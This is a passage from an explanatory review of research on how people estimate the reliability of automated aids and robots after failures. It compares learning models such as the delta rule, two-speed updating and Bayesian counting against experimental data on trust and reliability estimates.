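A failure can also be large because a single mistake looks bad, even if mistakes are rare. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, compared five ways of failing at the same task. They showed 326 people online a video of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. In one version, the gripper did not open and the arm pushed the bottle. In another, the arm froze for 15 seconds. In the other three, it smoothly handled the wrong object, putting a thermos in the trash, a stapler in the trash, or a marker pen in a mug. Other groups saw one of these failures followed immediately by a success, or only a success. Everyone then watched two more attempts, both successful.

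Before each video, participants bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. The researchers counted the rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, giving a score from −5 to +5. Like the stakes in the question-answering study, this score measures perceived reliability only loosely, since a participant who scores +5 could believe the robot is 70% reliable or 99% reliable.

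| What the robot did | Average change in score after the video |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

Each failure was one failed attempt out of one, so counting outcomes alone would have produced the same change in every row. Participants apparently judged what the failure revealed about the robot. One wrote that the robot was capable because it had moved the stapler successfully, but that it might not pick up the right item. The thermos result is more simply explained by the 42% of viewers who thought the robot had succeeded. The differences between the five failures are only suggestive, because each average has a standard error of 0.8 to 0.9 points and the overall test fell just short of the usual threshold for significance after correction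 for multiple tests (*q* = 0.068).

The effect faded quickly. After two successes, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, and every group's average was above its starting level. People who had seen an uncorrected failure still averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for those whose first video had ended in success. Violette and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, but the gap is more than five times its standard error. It may understate the real difference, because the higher average is close to the top of the scale.

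The gap may not be an estimation error, because a sensible observer should give a lower estimate after an uncorrected failure. One set of participants had seen the robot put the bottle in the trash in two videos out of three, and the other had seen it do so in all three. Most people in the second set had also seen a failure, but the robot corrected it within the same video. For someone who initially considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the best estimate after *s* successes in *n* attempts is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That gives 60% after two successes in three and 80% after three in three. Counting a corrected failure as a separate attempt makes the record three in four, which gives 67%, still above 60%. The videos also had no underlying success rate to compare the bets with, because a person operated the arm by remote control to act out each scene.

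### Fault size and changes in trust

Older experiments on changing reliability often measured trust, which does not translate directly into estimation error. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot in difficult scenarios that forced them to use its autonomous mode. The robot's reliability dropped at different points in the scenarios, and these drops affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. In a regression analysis, trust depended more on participants' own actions than on the robot's performance. A fall in trust after a failure could therefore partly reflect how people felt about their own driving, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a lower estimate of how often the robot succeeds.

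The best-known study of fault size, published by Lee and Moray in *Ergonomics* in 1992, also used trust ratings. It related operators' trust to faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant with automatic controllers. Fault size in that study meant the severity of the malfunction, whereas drop size in the vessel task is a change in how often the aid is wrong. In the first plant experiment in his 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee found that the effects of both temporary and continuous faults on trust spread over several trials.

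Drawing on this work, Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the automation returns to its earlier capability, from chronic ones, which are permanent. Trust falls and then recovers after an acute failure. After a chronic failure, it falls until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. In these terms, the vessel aid that dropped to 30% and recovered had an acute failure, and the one that dropped from 90% to 75% and stayed there had a chronic one.

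According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation can describe how trust changes in these data. In its simplest form, trust *T* moves towards the level *T*\* that the automation's present performance would support, at a speed proportional to the remaining gap:

d*T*/d*t* = (*T*\* − *T*)/τ.

The time constant τ sets how slowly trust responds. Once a fault is over, the gap shrinks by the factor e^(−*t*/τ). As an invented example, suppose τ is three trials and a severe fault has lowered trust by 4 points on a ten-point scale. About 1.5 points of the loss would remain after three trials and 0.2 after nine. If a milder fault had lowered trust by 2 points, about 0.7 would remain after three trials and 0.1 after nine. The loss from the severe fault would be larger at every stage, but both losses would halve in the same time.

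Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, explain that Lee and Moray's model used four separate values for fault size and included only one previous time step. Adding earlier steps did not improve the fit, which is consistent with a first-order process. But four values provide little information about faults of other sizes. Raeth and Reising extended the scale to cover every value from 0% to 100% and gave the model a longer memory, because they thought a model of pilots in combat would need it. They had no new measurements of trust to support these changes.

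The equation also implies that trust eventually returns fully to *T*\*, however large the fault. But Lee and See report that trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiment when the automation improved. They suggest this was because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller would have done. In the vessel task, participants saw the aid's recommendation and the correct answer for every vessel, even when they had rejected the advice, but the period of low reliability still had a lasting effect on their estimates.

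## How estimates change from one outcome to the next

One possible reason the effect lasts is that estimates lag behind actual reliability. An operator who revises an estimate only slightly after each outcome will be slow to recognize both a failure and a recovery. Strickland and colleagues used the vessel data to test seven of psychologists' exact models of how people learn probabilities.

### The delta rule

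The delta rule is the simplest of the models that did well:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. After each outcome, the estimate moves toward it by a fixed fraction of the gap between them. This fraction is the learning rate, *a*. Suppose the ship operator has an estimate of 86% and a learning rate of 0.02. If the aid gets the next vessel right, the gap is 14 points and the estimate rises by 0.28 points. If the aid gets it wrong, the gap is 86 points and the estimate falls by 1.72 points. Because the operator expected the aid to be right, one mistake cancels about six successes, even though the learning rate is the same for both. This doesn't bias the estimate. When an aid is right 90% of the time, successes are nine times as common as mistakes, and their effects balance at an estimate of 90%.

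Applying the rule repeatedly produces a weighted average of the operator's starting belief and every outcome they have seen. The latest outcome has a weight of *a*, the one before it *a*(1 − *a*), the one before that *a*(1 − *a*)², and so on. After *t* outcomes, the starting belief still has a weight of (1 − *a*)^*t*. With a learning rate of 0.02, an outcome loses half its weight in about 34 cases, and the starting belief makes up 45% of the estimate after 40 cases. With a rate of 0.35, the last five outcomes make up 88% of the estimate.

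A high learning rate *a* shortens the lag but makes the estimate unsteady. If an aid is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the estimate varies around 90% with a standard deviation of √(0.09*a*/(2 − *a*)). This is about 3 percentage points when *a* is 0.02 and 14 when *a* is 0.35.

The learning rate, *a*, also sets the size of the recency effect. From the same starting point, an operator's estimate ends up exactly *a* higher after a success than after a mistake, so a rate of 0.02 implies a difference of only 2 points. Hutchinson and colleagues found that the latest outcome had a large effect on estimates in the vessel task. When Strickland and colleagues fitted the delta rule to those data, it underpredicted this effect. Raising the learning rate to match the effect made the rule fit the slower changes badly.

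Participants gave extra weight to recent outcomes, but they could not have learned to do so from the order of the outcomes, in which a success was slightly more likely after a mistake. Outside the laboratory, this extra weight is often sensible. For example, a system under cyberattack that was wrong a minute ago is likely to be wrong again.

### Two speeds

The two-speed rule, which Strickland and colleagues call a two-kernel delta rule, combines a long memory with quick reactions. The operator keeps two running estimates of the aid's reliability that start from the same belief: a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. The operator normally answers with the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed.

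The following example uses learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points, which are average values fitted to one of the vessel groups. Both estimates start at 86%.

| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Operator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 86.0% | 86.0% | 0 | 86.0% |
| Wrong | 83.4% | 55.9% | 27.5 | 83.4% |
| Wrong | 80.9% | 36.3% | 44.6 | 36.3% |
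| Right | 81.5% | 58.6% | 22.9 | 81.5% |

After two mistakes in a row, the operator's answer falls to 36%, and a single success brings it back above 80%. The slow estimate is still 4.5 points below where it began and will take many more successes to recover. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the operator's trust in the aid had recovered almost at once.

### Counting, revising in steps, and remembering

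Other models do without a constant learning rate. The fixed-reliability Bayesian model, which Strickland and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, describes an operator who assumes that the aid's reliability never changes. Such an operator counts outcomes. If the starting belief is worth *p* imaginary successes and *q* imaginary mistakes, and the aid then gets *C* of *N* cases right, the estimate is

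(*p* + *C*)/(*p* + *q* + *N*).

With *p* = 8 and *q* = 2, the estimate in the ship case would be 88% after the first 40 cases, 71% at the end of the bad spell and 80% after 160 cases. Counting cases this way is equivalent to using a delta rule whose learning rate shrinks with experience, from 1/11 at the first case to 1/170 at the last. Experienced operators would therefore react very slowly to a breakdown. Suppose an aid has been right in 900 of 1,000 cases and an attack then cuts its reliability to 50% for 40 cases. An operator who only counts cases would lower the estimate from 90% to just 88.5%, while one who follows a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.02 would lower it to about 68%.

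In a model by Gallistel and colleagues, operators keep their estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold. Strickland and colleagues named this model after the saying "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". An operator who decides that the estimate is wrong looks for a point at which the aid changed and makes a new estimate using only the outcomes since then. The operator can also later decide that an earlier change never happened.

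In this stepwise model, a failure can have a lasting effect without any lag in the usual sense. If we ignore starting beliefs, a ship operator who correctly recognized that the aid's reliability changed after cases 40 and 80 would end with an estimate of 90%, which is correct. If the operator noticed the failure but not the recovery, the final estimate would be based on all 120 cases from case 41 onward. The aid got 92 of those right, so the estimate would be 77%.

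Whether people revise their estimates in steps seems to depend partly on the experiment. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, had 60 people, mostly students, estimate the share of blue rings in a box from 2,000 single draws, while the share slowly rose and fell. Some participants had to drag a slider and then click a button to change their estimate, while for others the slider followed the mouse. Half of each group knew the contents of the box might change.

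| Changing the estimate | Told the box might change? | Average draws between changes | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laborious | No | 40 | 31 points |
| Laborious | Yes | 10 | 16 points |
| Easy | No | 8 | 28 points |
| Easy | Yes | 5 | 26 points |

People who could easily change their estimate did so far more often, so some of the steps in earlier studies probably came from the response method. The slider in the vessel task reset, so participants did not have this reason to repeat their last answer. Forsgren and colleagues also conclude that beliefs about a task can alter learning rates, because participants who knew that the box might change were more accurate. Participants in the vessel task had no warning of a possible change.

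Memory sampling is a different explanation, in which the operator keeps no running estimate. In one version, an operator asked for an estimate recalls a single past case, usually a recent one, and bases the answer on it. The chance of recalling each case equals its weight in the delta rule, so the two models agree when averaged over many answers, but individual answers differ. With a learning rate of 0.02, a mistake from 100 cases ago lowers a running estimate by about a quarter of a point. Under memory sampling, the same mistake lowers roughly one answer in 380 to near zero and doesn't affect the others. If the operator recalled many cases each time and averaged them, the difference between the models would disappear.

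There is good evidence that people sometimes make decisions in this way. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* (Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues, 2017), 21 people chose repeatedly between two slot machines, and each play came with a picture of a different object. Now and then the researchers showed a picture from an earlier play, on average 39 trials old, and asked whether the participant recognised it. If that play had won, the participant became more likely to choose the same machine next, and if it had lost, less likely. The effect was about as large as that of a reward two or three plays earlier.

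If operators judge aids in the same way, a reminder of an old failure could lower their estimate long after the failure had lost almost all its weight in a running average. This is a guess because the slot-machine players chose between machines and did not estimate how reliable either one was. Memory-based models can produce realistic reliability estimates, though. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021) describes one for a visual search task with drones, and the model's internal estimate of the automation's reliability mirrored people's own ratings.

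Strickland and colleagues also tested two other forms of memory sampling. In one, the operator answers with either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes. In the other, the operator recalls what happened after earlier occurrences of the most recent sequence, such as a success followed by a mistake.

### Which rule fits the vessel data

Strickland and colleagues fitted the seven learning models, and an eighth with no learning, to each of the 240 participants separately. Fitting individuals matters because averages can hide how people learn. If 30 people each drop their estimate abruptly but at different moments, their average estimate declines smoothly.

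The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that combines how badly a model fits with a penalty for each adjustable quantity, so lower is better. The two-speed rule has two more adjustable quantities than the delta rule, which added about 10 points per person to its score over 160 answers. It still had the best total score in seven of the eight groups. In the other group, whose aid started at 55% reliability, recency-based memory sampling scored best. That result was largely due to one participant with unusual answers, and without that person the two-speed rule scored best there too.

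The margins were much smaller after a small drop in reliability. The model with no learning scored 2,978 points worse than the two-speed rule in the large-drop group, but only 274 points worse in the small-drop group. With about 30 people in each group, that is roughly 100 points per person compared with nine.

For 83% of participants, one model was clearly better than the rest. The table gives the shares of these participants in the drop experiment.

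| Best model | 60-point drop | 40-point drop | 20-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed rule | 17% | 48% | 21% |
| Delta rule | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Sampling one case, usually recent | 9% | 0% | 11% |
| Sampling the latest case or the average | 17% | 4% | 5% |
| Sampling by recent sequence | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Revising only when the estimate seems broken | 17% | 9% | 11% |
| Fixed reliability | 9% | 0% | 0% |
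| No learning | 4% | 26% | 47% |

These percentages are consistent with groups of 23, 23 and 19 people, so each person accounts for four or five percentage points and small differences mean little. Even so, people varied widely. In every group, the rule with the best total score was clearly the best for fewer than half of the classified people. In the group whose aid started at 95% and changed every 40 cases, the stepwise model and the two-speed rule were equally common, at 37% each. The fixed-reliability model never accounted for more than 9% of a group's classified people.

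Across all eight groups, between 4% and 47% of the classified participants were best described by no learning. (Strickland and colleagues give the range as 7% to 47% in their text, but their table has 4% for the large-drop group.)

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) suggests that people can fail to learn one thing about a system while still learning another. In the study, 200 people judged whether an AI was right about which colour of dots was more numerous. The numbers were equal, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. For one group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. After 30 trials, 44% of this group got 60% or fewer of their remaining judgements right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other three groups.

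Li and Steyvers explained the results with an error-driven rule similar to the delta rule. It adjusts a person's general trust in the AI and the weight the person gives to the AI's confidence. (The rule works in log-odds, so its learning rates are not comparable with those from the vessel data.) The people who failed had much lower learning rates than the others for the weight on confidence, but they did not differ clearly in how fast they adjusted their general trust. Some vessel participants with flat estimates may likewise have been looking for something else, such as a type of vessel that the aid usually got wrong, although no such pattern existed.

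### What one slow learning rate predicts

The delta rule makes an exact prediction about drop size. Suppose the operator's estimate is correct when the aid's reliability falls by *D* points for *n* cases. On average, each outcome closes a fraction *a* of the gap between the estimate and the new reliability, and leaves 1 − *a* of it. The error at the end of the failure is therefore

+*D*(1 − *a*)^*n*.

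When the aid recovers, the operator underestimates it by *D*[1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*], the amount by which the estimate has fallen. The gap then closes at the same rate as before, so after *j* cases of recovery the error is

−*D*[1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*](1 − *a*)^*j*.

The table applies these formulas to the drop experiment, with 40 cases of failure, 80 of recovery and a learning rate of 0.02.

| Drop size | Error at the end of the drop | Error as the aid recovers | Error after 80 more cases |
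|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | +27 | −33 | −6.6 |
| 40 points | +18 | −22 | −4.4 |
| 20 points | +9 | −11 | −2.2 |

If every operator has the same learning rate, the lasting error is proportional to the drop. Operators with a very high learning rate forget the failure during the recovery, and those with a very low rate hardly register it, so the lasting error is largest in between. With 40 cases of failure and 80 of recovery, an operator who was well calibrated beforehand has the largest average error at a constant learning rate of about 0.01. That error is 4/27 of the drop, or about 15%, which comes to 8.9, 5.9 and 3.0 points for the three drops in the table.

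### The same calculation with fitted rates

The slow learning rate appeared to differ between the vessel groups, averaging 0.04 after the large drop, 0.02 after the medium drop and 0.01 after the small one. The next table shows the slow estimate through all 160 cases, calculated from these rates and the fitted starting beliefs. The values are illustrations based on group averages, not participants' answers, and they leave out the fast estimate. The last column compares each final estimate with the one the same operator would have reached if the aid had never failed.

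| Drop size | Starting belief | Slow rate | Before the drop | End of the drop | After 80 more cases | Points lost because of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 84% | 0.04 | 88.8% | 41.5% | 88.1% | 1.8 |
| 40 points | 80% | 0.02 | 85.5% | 65.8% | 85.2% | 4.4 |
| 20 points | 77% | 0.01 | 81.3% | 77.6% | 84.4% | 3.0 |

The group with the largest drop now has the smallest lasting error, because its operators learn fast enough to lose most of their confidence during the failure and regain it afterwards. A larger failure need not leave a larger final error if it also makes people learn faster. Learning faster would be reasonable, since old outcomes are a poor guide to an aid that has just changed dramatically.

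In the small-drop row, the final estimate is higher than the estimate before the failure because the operator started with a low opinion of the aid and was still revising it upwards when the aid failed. A researcher who compared only these two estimates would conclude that the drop did no lasting harm, although it left the final estimate three points lower than it would otherwise have been. The researcher could see that difference only by comparing the operator with people whose aid never failed.

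The reversed order is far from certain. Each average rate has a standard error of about 0.01, and Strickland and colleagues did not single out the slow rates when they tested for differences between groups. If all three groups really had a rate of 0.02, the losses would return to 6.6, 4.4 and 2.2 points. Using a group's average rate can also give the wrong average loss, because the lasting error doesn't change in proportion to the rate. If half the people in a group have a rate of 0.01 and half have a rate of 0.07, the average rate is 0.04. After the 60-point drop, they would lose an average of 4.5 points, compared with 1.8 if everyone had a rate of 0.04.

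Adding the fast estimate changes the course of the recovery more than its end. With the large-drop group's average values, and with the variation from single outcomes smoothed out, the fast estimate overtakes the slow one soon after the aid recovers. From roughly the fifth good case to the twelfth, the two differ by more than the threshold, and the operator answers between 81% and 89%. The gap then falls below the threshold, so the operator uses the slow estimate again and the answer drops to about 61%, although the aid is working well. By the end of the 80 cases, both estimates are near 90% and the slow one determines most answers. An operator's answers may therefore rise quickly after a failure and then fall again.

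### How much of the error is lag

Lag can explain both overestimates during a failure and underestimates after it, at least over the length of the vessel experiments. At a learning rate of 0.01, an error takes 69 cases to halve, and the recovery lasted only 80 cases. An experiment would need several hundred cases of recovery to distinguish a slowly fading effect from a permanent one.

The delta rule updates an estimate after each outcome, regardless of how much time has passed. At a rate of 0.02, an operator who sees 100 outcomes a day would lose nearly all of the error within three days, while someone who uses an aid twice a week would need about four months to lose half of it. Lag can therefore last a long time where operators seldom see outcomes. But it always shrinks as good outcomes accumulate, so an underestimate that stayed the same through hundreds of them would need another explanation.

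Lag also can't explain errors that existed before the aid failed. When an operator's starting estimate is low, slow updating keeps it low for longer, but the updating rule doesn't explain why it was low to begin with.

In Forsgren and colleagues' ring task, lag accounted for only 10% to 20% of people's average absolute error across two experiments. Changing the estimate too rarely accounted for another 5% to 33%, and most of the error came from other sources. These figures probably understate how much lag contributes to the average error after a failure. Random variation in people's answers adds to their absolute error, but it largely cancels out when researchers average the answers of a group. The share of blue rings also rose and fell smoothly, so people never had to catch up with a sudden change like a failure.

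The ship operator's estimate shows how a researcher could recognise an error too large to be lag. It fell from 86% to 62% over 40 cases at 50% reliability, which implies a learning rate of about 0.027. At that rate, 80 good cases should have brought it back to 87%, but it reached only 78%. With any constant learning rate, the delta rule can leave an operator who starts at 86% with an underestimate of at most about 7 points at the end, and this operator's was 12. The estimate fell faster than it rose, as it would if the operator had a higher learning rate for the system's mistakes than for its successes.

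## Whether failures count for more than successes

Researchers often find that people lower their opinion of an automated system more after a failure than they raise it after a success, but this can happen even when failures carry no extra weight. Under the delta rule, an operator who believes that an aid is 90% reliable moves the estimate nine times as far after a mistake as after a success, even with the same learning rate, because the estimate is 90 points from the outcome after a mistake and only 10 points from it after a success. Failures carry extra weight only if the learning rate is higher after a mistake than after a success.

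Let *a*₊ be the learning rate after successes, *a*₋ the rate after mistakes, and *k* the ratio *a*₋/*a*₊. If the aid's actual reliability is *r*, the operator's estimate *e* stops drifting when the average rise from successes equals the average fall from mistakes:

*r* *a*₊(1 − *e*) = (1 − *r*) *a*₋ *e*.

Rearranging gives

*e*/(1 − *e*) = (1/*k*) × *r*/(1 − *r*),

so the odds that the operator settles on are the true odds divided by *k*. With equal rates, the estimate settles at the correct value. If *k* is 2, the estimate for an aid that is right 90% of the time settles at 82%, and further experience doesn't improve it. Lag fades as good outcomes accumulate, but this error lasts as long as the aid keeps making its usual mistakes.

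Unequal rates also make an estimate fall faster than it recovers, as the ship operator's did. A rate of 0.0134 after successes and 0.0214 after mistakes (*k* = 1.6) reproduces the fall to 62% and the partial return to 78% to within half a point. The same rates would hold the estimate at about 85% while the aid stayed at 90%, close to the operator's estimate before the bad spell. So failures would not need much extra weight to produce errors this large. The seven learning models that Strickland and colleagues fitted to the vessel data treat mistakes and successes alike, so evidence for unequal rates has to come from other experiments.

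### Trust after every picture

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to rate their trust in an aid after each of 40 memory tests. Participants first studied 150 pictures. In each test, they saw one of those pictures beside a new picture and chose the one they remembered. The aid then recommended left or right, and participants made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and marked their trust on a line. The researchers converted each mark to a 0–100 score. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

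Earlier studies had included very few failures. In Lee and Moray's plant experiment, for example, the pump failed on 2 of 50 trials. Participants in the 70% group, by contrast, saw 12 failures in 40 trials. The table shows the average change in trust for each combination that occurred often enough to analyse.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
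| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of the advice by comparing cases that were otherwise the same. When both of the participant's choices were wrong, bad advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and good advice raised it by 1.6. When both were right, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2. Failures therefore changed trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as successes did, and the researchers concluded that failures have the stronger effect.

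Most of that difference could reflect people having more trust to lose than to gain. After the last trial, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, or about 71 overall. If a failure moves trust a fixed fraction of the way to 0, and a success moves it the same fraction of the way to 100, then at 71 a failure lowers trust 71/29 ≈ 2.4 times as much as a success raises it. The observed ratios are only slightly higher and imply a *k* of about 1.1 to 1.3. These estimates are rough because average trust during the session may have differed from trust at the end. If it was 65, *k* would be between 1.4 and 1.7.

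By the end of the session, trust had 43 points left to rise in the 70% group but only 18 in the 90% group. If the equal-weight explanation were right, a success should have raised trust by much more in the 70% group, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on the size of the changes. With 75 people split into three groups, they could have missed a real effect. Trust may also not follow the delta rule closely enough to estimate *k* from averages.

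Participants' trust also depended on things that don't affect how often the aid is right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if people abandoned a correct answer to follow it, but by 3.7 if they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Part of the difference may instead arise because people who already trust an aid less probably overrule it more readily, and they have less trust to lose. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led someone to change a wrong answer, and by 1.2 when it only confirmed a correct one. When people ended up with the wrong answer, wrong advice seemed to lower trust more if their first choice had been right (5.0 points) than if it had been wrong (4.2), though that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). People were apparently rating how much the aid had helped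 them as well as how often it was right, so failures could count for more in trust ratings without counting for more in reliability estimates.

Li and Steyvers tested for unequal weights more directly by fitting separate learning rates for an AI's correct and wrong answers. Their AI was right half the time, so neither outcome was rarer. The two rates were nearly equal in the standard condition. The rate was higher for wrong answers when the AI was overconfident, and higher for correct answers when it was underconfident. People seem to have learned most from the most informative outcomes, rather than giving failures more weight in general. But people may react differently to the rare mistakes of a reliable aid than to those of an AI that is wrong half the time.

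### When the errors come

If operators weight recent outcomes more heavily, the same number of errors should do more damage late in a session than early. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, tested this with 60 younger and 60 older adults, who drove a simulated farm vehicle for an hour while an automated system warned them of deer. Participants could press the space bar to look outside and check, but this interrupted another task. The system made 11 errors over 240 events of 15 seconds each, so it was 95.4% reliable. Depending on the group, the errors occurred in the first half of the hour, in the second half or throughout.

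Overall, people whose system made its errors in the second half gave lower reliability estimates than the other groups. The difference came from the older adults. The timing of the errors affected younger adults' trust ratings but did not significantly affect their reliability estimates.

Operators could show the timing effect without giving failures extra weight. With all 11 errors in one half, the system was right 91% of the time in that half and always right in the other. An operator who follows the delta rule with the same learning rate, 0.02, for successes and failures would end up estimating the system's reliability at about 99% after early errors and 91% after late ones. Sanchez also suggests that half an hour of faultless performance may have raised people's expectations, making the errors more surprising.

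Most participants underestimated the system's reliability, but they may not have counted the times it was correctly silent as successes. In 179 of the 240 events, there was no deer and the system gave no alarm. It was right in 50 of the other 61 events, or 82%. An operator who overlooked those 179 events could therefore estimate 82% while giving errors and successes equal weight, so a low estimate does not necessarily show that errors counted for more.

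Sanchez also looked for the first-failure effect that Wickens and Xu had proposed, in which the first failure of an automated system reduces trust and use more than later ones do. Sanchez compared how many people looked outside just before and just after each error. Most errors caused no sharp change. Checking rose noticeably after the first error only when half an hour of perfect performance had preceded it. In the other groups, many people were already checking in the first minute, so they probably expected errors from the start.

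An operator who simply counts outcomes would do the opposite. If their starting belief is equivalent to having seen eight successes and two mistakes, a mistake on the first case lowers their estimate by 7 points, while a mistake after 120 successes lowers it by less than 1. Under the delta rule, the late mistake has a slightly larger effect than the early one. A strong reaction to a first failure after a long faultless run fits better with the stepwise model, in which people keep their estimate until something convinces them that it is wrong. But the evidence is limited, because each combination of age, error type and timing had only ten people, and looking outside more often doesn't necessarily mean that someone has lowered their estimate.

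The effect of a failure can also depend on the failures before it. Sanchez notes that during a long run of faults in Lee and Moray's experiment, operators' trust began to rise again, perhaps because they had got used to a faulty system. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of people working with a robot, a severe failure reduced trust more if it followed a mild one, but the earlier failure had little apparent effect on people's ratings of the robot's intelligence. The order of failures can evidently affect trust without affecting judgements of ability, which is another reason for caution in using trust ratings to study reliability estimates.

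### Mistakes on easy cases

People may give more weight to some mistakes because of what they suggest about the system. Two target-detection experiments tested this with mistakes on tasks that people find easy. In the first, an aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it made mistakes either on difficult trials only or on both kinds. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials, disagreed with it more and performed worse overall than people who had seen it fail only on difficult ones. The second experiment also compared misses with false alarms and found similar effects. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis for generative AI, arguing that errors on easy tasks are more surprising.

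People who can't do easy tasks usually can't do hard ones either, so it is reasonable to doubt a person who fails at something easy. But the tasks that are hard for a machine often differ from those that are hard for a person. An aid that misses an obvious target because of glare may still be excellent at finding camouflaged ones, and an operator who doesn't know this will reject good advice where they need it most. The researchers recommended telling operators about the automation's specific limits.

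Learning rates describe this kind of error badly, because the operator may count every outcome correctly and still apply what they learned from easy cases to hard ones. In the vessel task, no type of ship was harder for the aid than any other, so such an inference could only have misled participants.

### The expectation that machines are perfect

Another explanation for harsh reactions to failure is the perfect automation schema. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* as a combination of high initial expectations of automated systems and an unforgiving response when they fail. They wrote a new questionnaire to measure the schema because an earlier one had poor internal consistency (answers to questions about the same trait did not agree well).

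High expectations alone can't explain why people would end up trusting a machine less than a human adviser. Suppose an operator believes the machine is 95% reliable and the adviser 75%, and each makes one mistake. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both, the estimates fall to 85.5% and 67.5%. The machine loses more points but stays ahead, as it would at any shared learning rate below 1. It would fall behind only if people were also less forgiving of machines.

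Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested both parts of the idea in an online experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task. They described the source of the advice as an AI, a human expert or a human novice, depending on the group. For every participant, the advice was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again.

The results supported neither part of the schema. People rated the human expert as most reliable, then the AI, then the novice, so they did not start by assuming that the machine was best. Measures of perceived reliability, trust and behaviour all fell when the advice became imperfect and recovered when it became perfect again. Forgiveness did not differ between the advisers. Rieger and colleagues concluded that people have an *imperfect* automation schema. In a glossary entry, *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and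 colleagues add that trust rebuilds slowly after a failure, as correct recommendations accumulate.

The perfect automation schema may still apply to some tasks. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports a series of experiments that began with a complex categorisation task, where the schema did not hold, and then moved to a task more like the one in which earlier studies had found it. Experience with machines may matter too. Sanchez ran the farm-vehicle task with 20 young adults who had driven real agricultural vehicles, and they checked the system's alarms more often than young adults without that experience. Sanchez suggests that farmers are used to robust equipment and may take any error as a sign of permanent damage. But the two groups did not differ in their trust ratings or reliability estimates.

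Rieger and colleagues' result could also be consistent with people reacting more strongly to mistakes than to successes, as long as they do so equally for humans and machines. They would then forgive both equally and underestimate both.

### What people infer from one robot failure

In the robot study by Violette and colleagues, whether a failure counted for more than a success depended on what went wrong. A video of the robot putting the bottle in the trash raised the average score by 1.31 points on a scale from −5 to +5. The average score fell by more than that after the robot pushed the bottle or froze, but by less after it put a stapler in the trash.

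These averages are imprecise, but participants' explanations support the same conclusion. Almost half of the people who saw the robot push the bottle or freeze mentioned the failure as a reason to bet against it (14 of 30 and 12 of 28), compared with only 3 of the 30 who saw it throw away the stapler. Violette and colleagues suggest that people may give a robot partial credit for the steps it does well, or may distinguish what it knows from what it can physically do. Some viewers of the marker video thought the robot had disobeyed.

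A success straight after the failure made a large difference. In groups whose first video showed a failure and then a success, average scores rose by between 0.23 and 1.93 points, and the researchers detected no difference between these groups and the one that saw only a success. Viewers probably saw the failure and the success as a single attempt that eventually worked, because if they had treated them as separate outcomes, their scores should have risen less than after a success alone.

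People who had seen an uncorrected failure also became more optimistic after two further successes. Of these 145 participants, 90 then mentioned past success as a reason to bet on the robot. One wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved". Someone who thinks a fault has been fixed has little reason to keep including the earlier failure in an average. But Violette and colleagues warn that people's opinion of the robot would probably not stay high if it failed repeatedly.

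### Why some estimates recover and others stay low

The X-ray and robot studies found good recovery, while the vessel experiments found a lasting underestimate. One important difference is that the X-ray advice became perfect again and the robot succeeded in both later videos, whereas the vessel aid went back to being wrong in one case out of ten. Extra weight on failures affects the estimate only when failures occur, so even an operator with a large *k* will eventually reach 100% if the system becomes perfect again. If the system returns to 90% instead, each new mistake pushes the estimate down again, and the operator settles below the correct value.

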